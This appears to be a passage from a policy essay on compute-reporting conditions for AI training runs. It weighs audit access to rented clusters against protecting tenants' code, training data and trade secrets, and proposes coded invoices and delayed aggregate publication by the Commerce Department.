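The Defense Department's clause on cyber incidents would be a bad template for a compute condition in one respect. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, it makes contractors preserve complete copies of affected systems and give officials access to information and equipment. On a rented cluster, those copies could include a private developer's code, training data and model.

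To check a report on a training run, an inspector needs only the number of chips, the dates, the measured utilisation and the name of the owner. The provider could give assessors invoices with a code in place of each tenant's name, and reveal the name only if the invoice and the report disagreed. Assessors often work for several competing providers, so they would have to keep each provider's records separate.

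The reports would still be sensitive, because a rival could use the size and start date of a training run to estimate when to expect a new model and how large it might be. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority and exempts confidential business information from public records requests. Sending reports only to the Commerce Department, as in the sample clause, would also keep them away from agencies that buy AI from the tenant's competitors.

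Secrecy can also protect a provider that misleads the government. When ProPublica asked about Microsoft's security plan, the Pentagon said it considers the information in such plans proprietary. The public learned what the plan omitted because someone gave reporters a copy. The Commerce Department could publish, after a delay of a year or so, how many large runs each provider had reported and how often inspectors had found a discrepancy. There are so few frontier developers that a shorter delay might let competitors work out whose runs they were.
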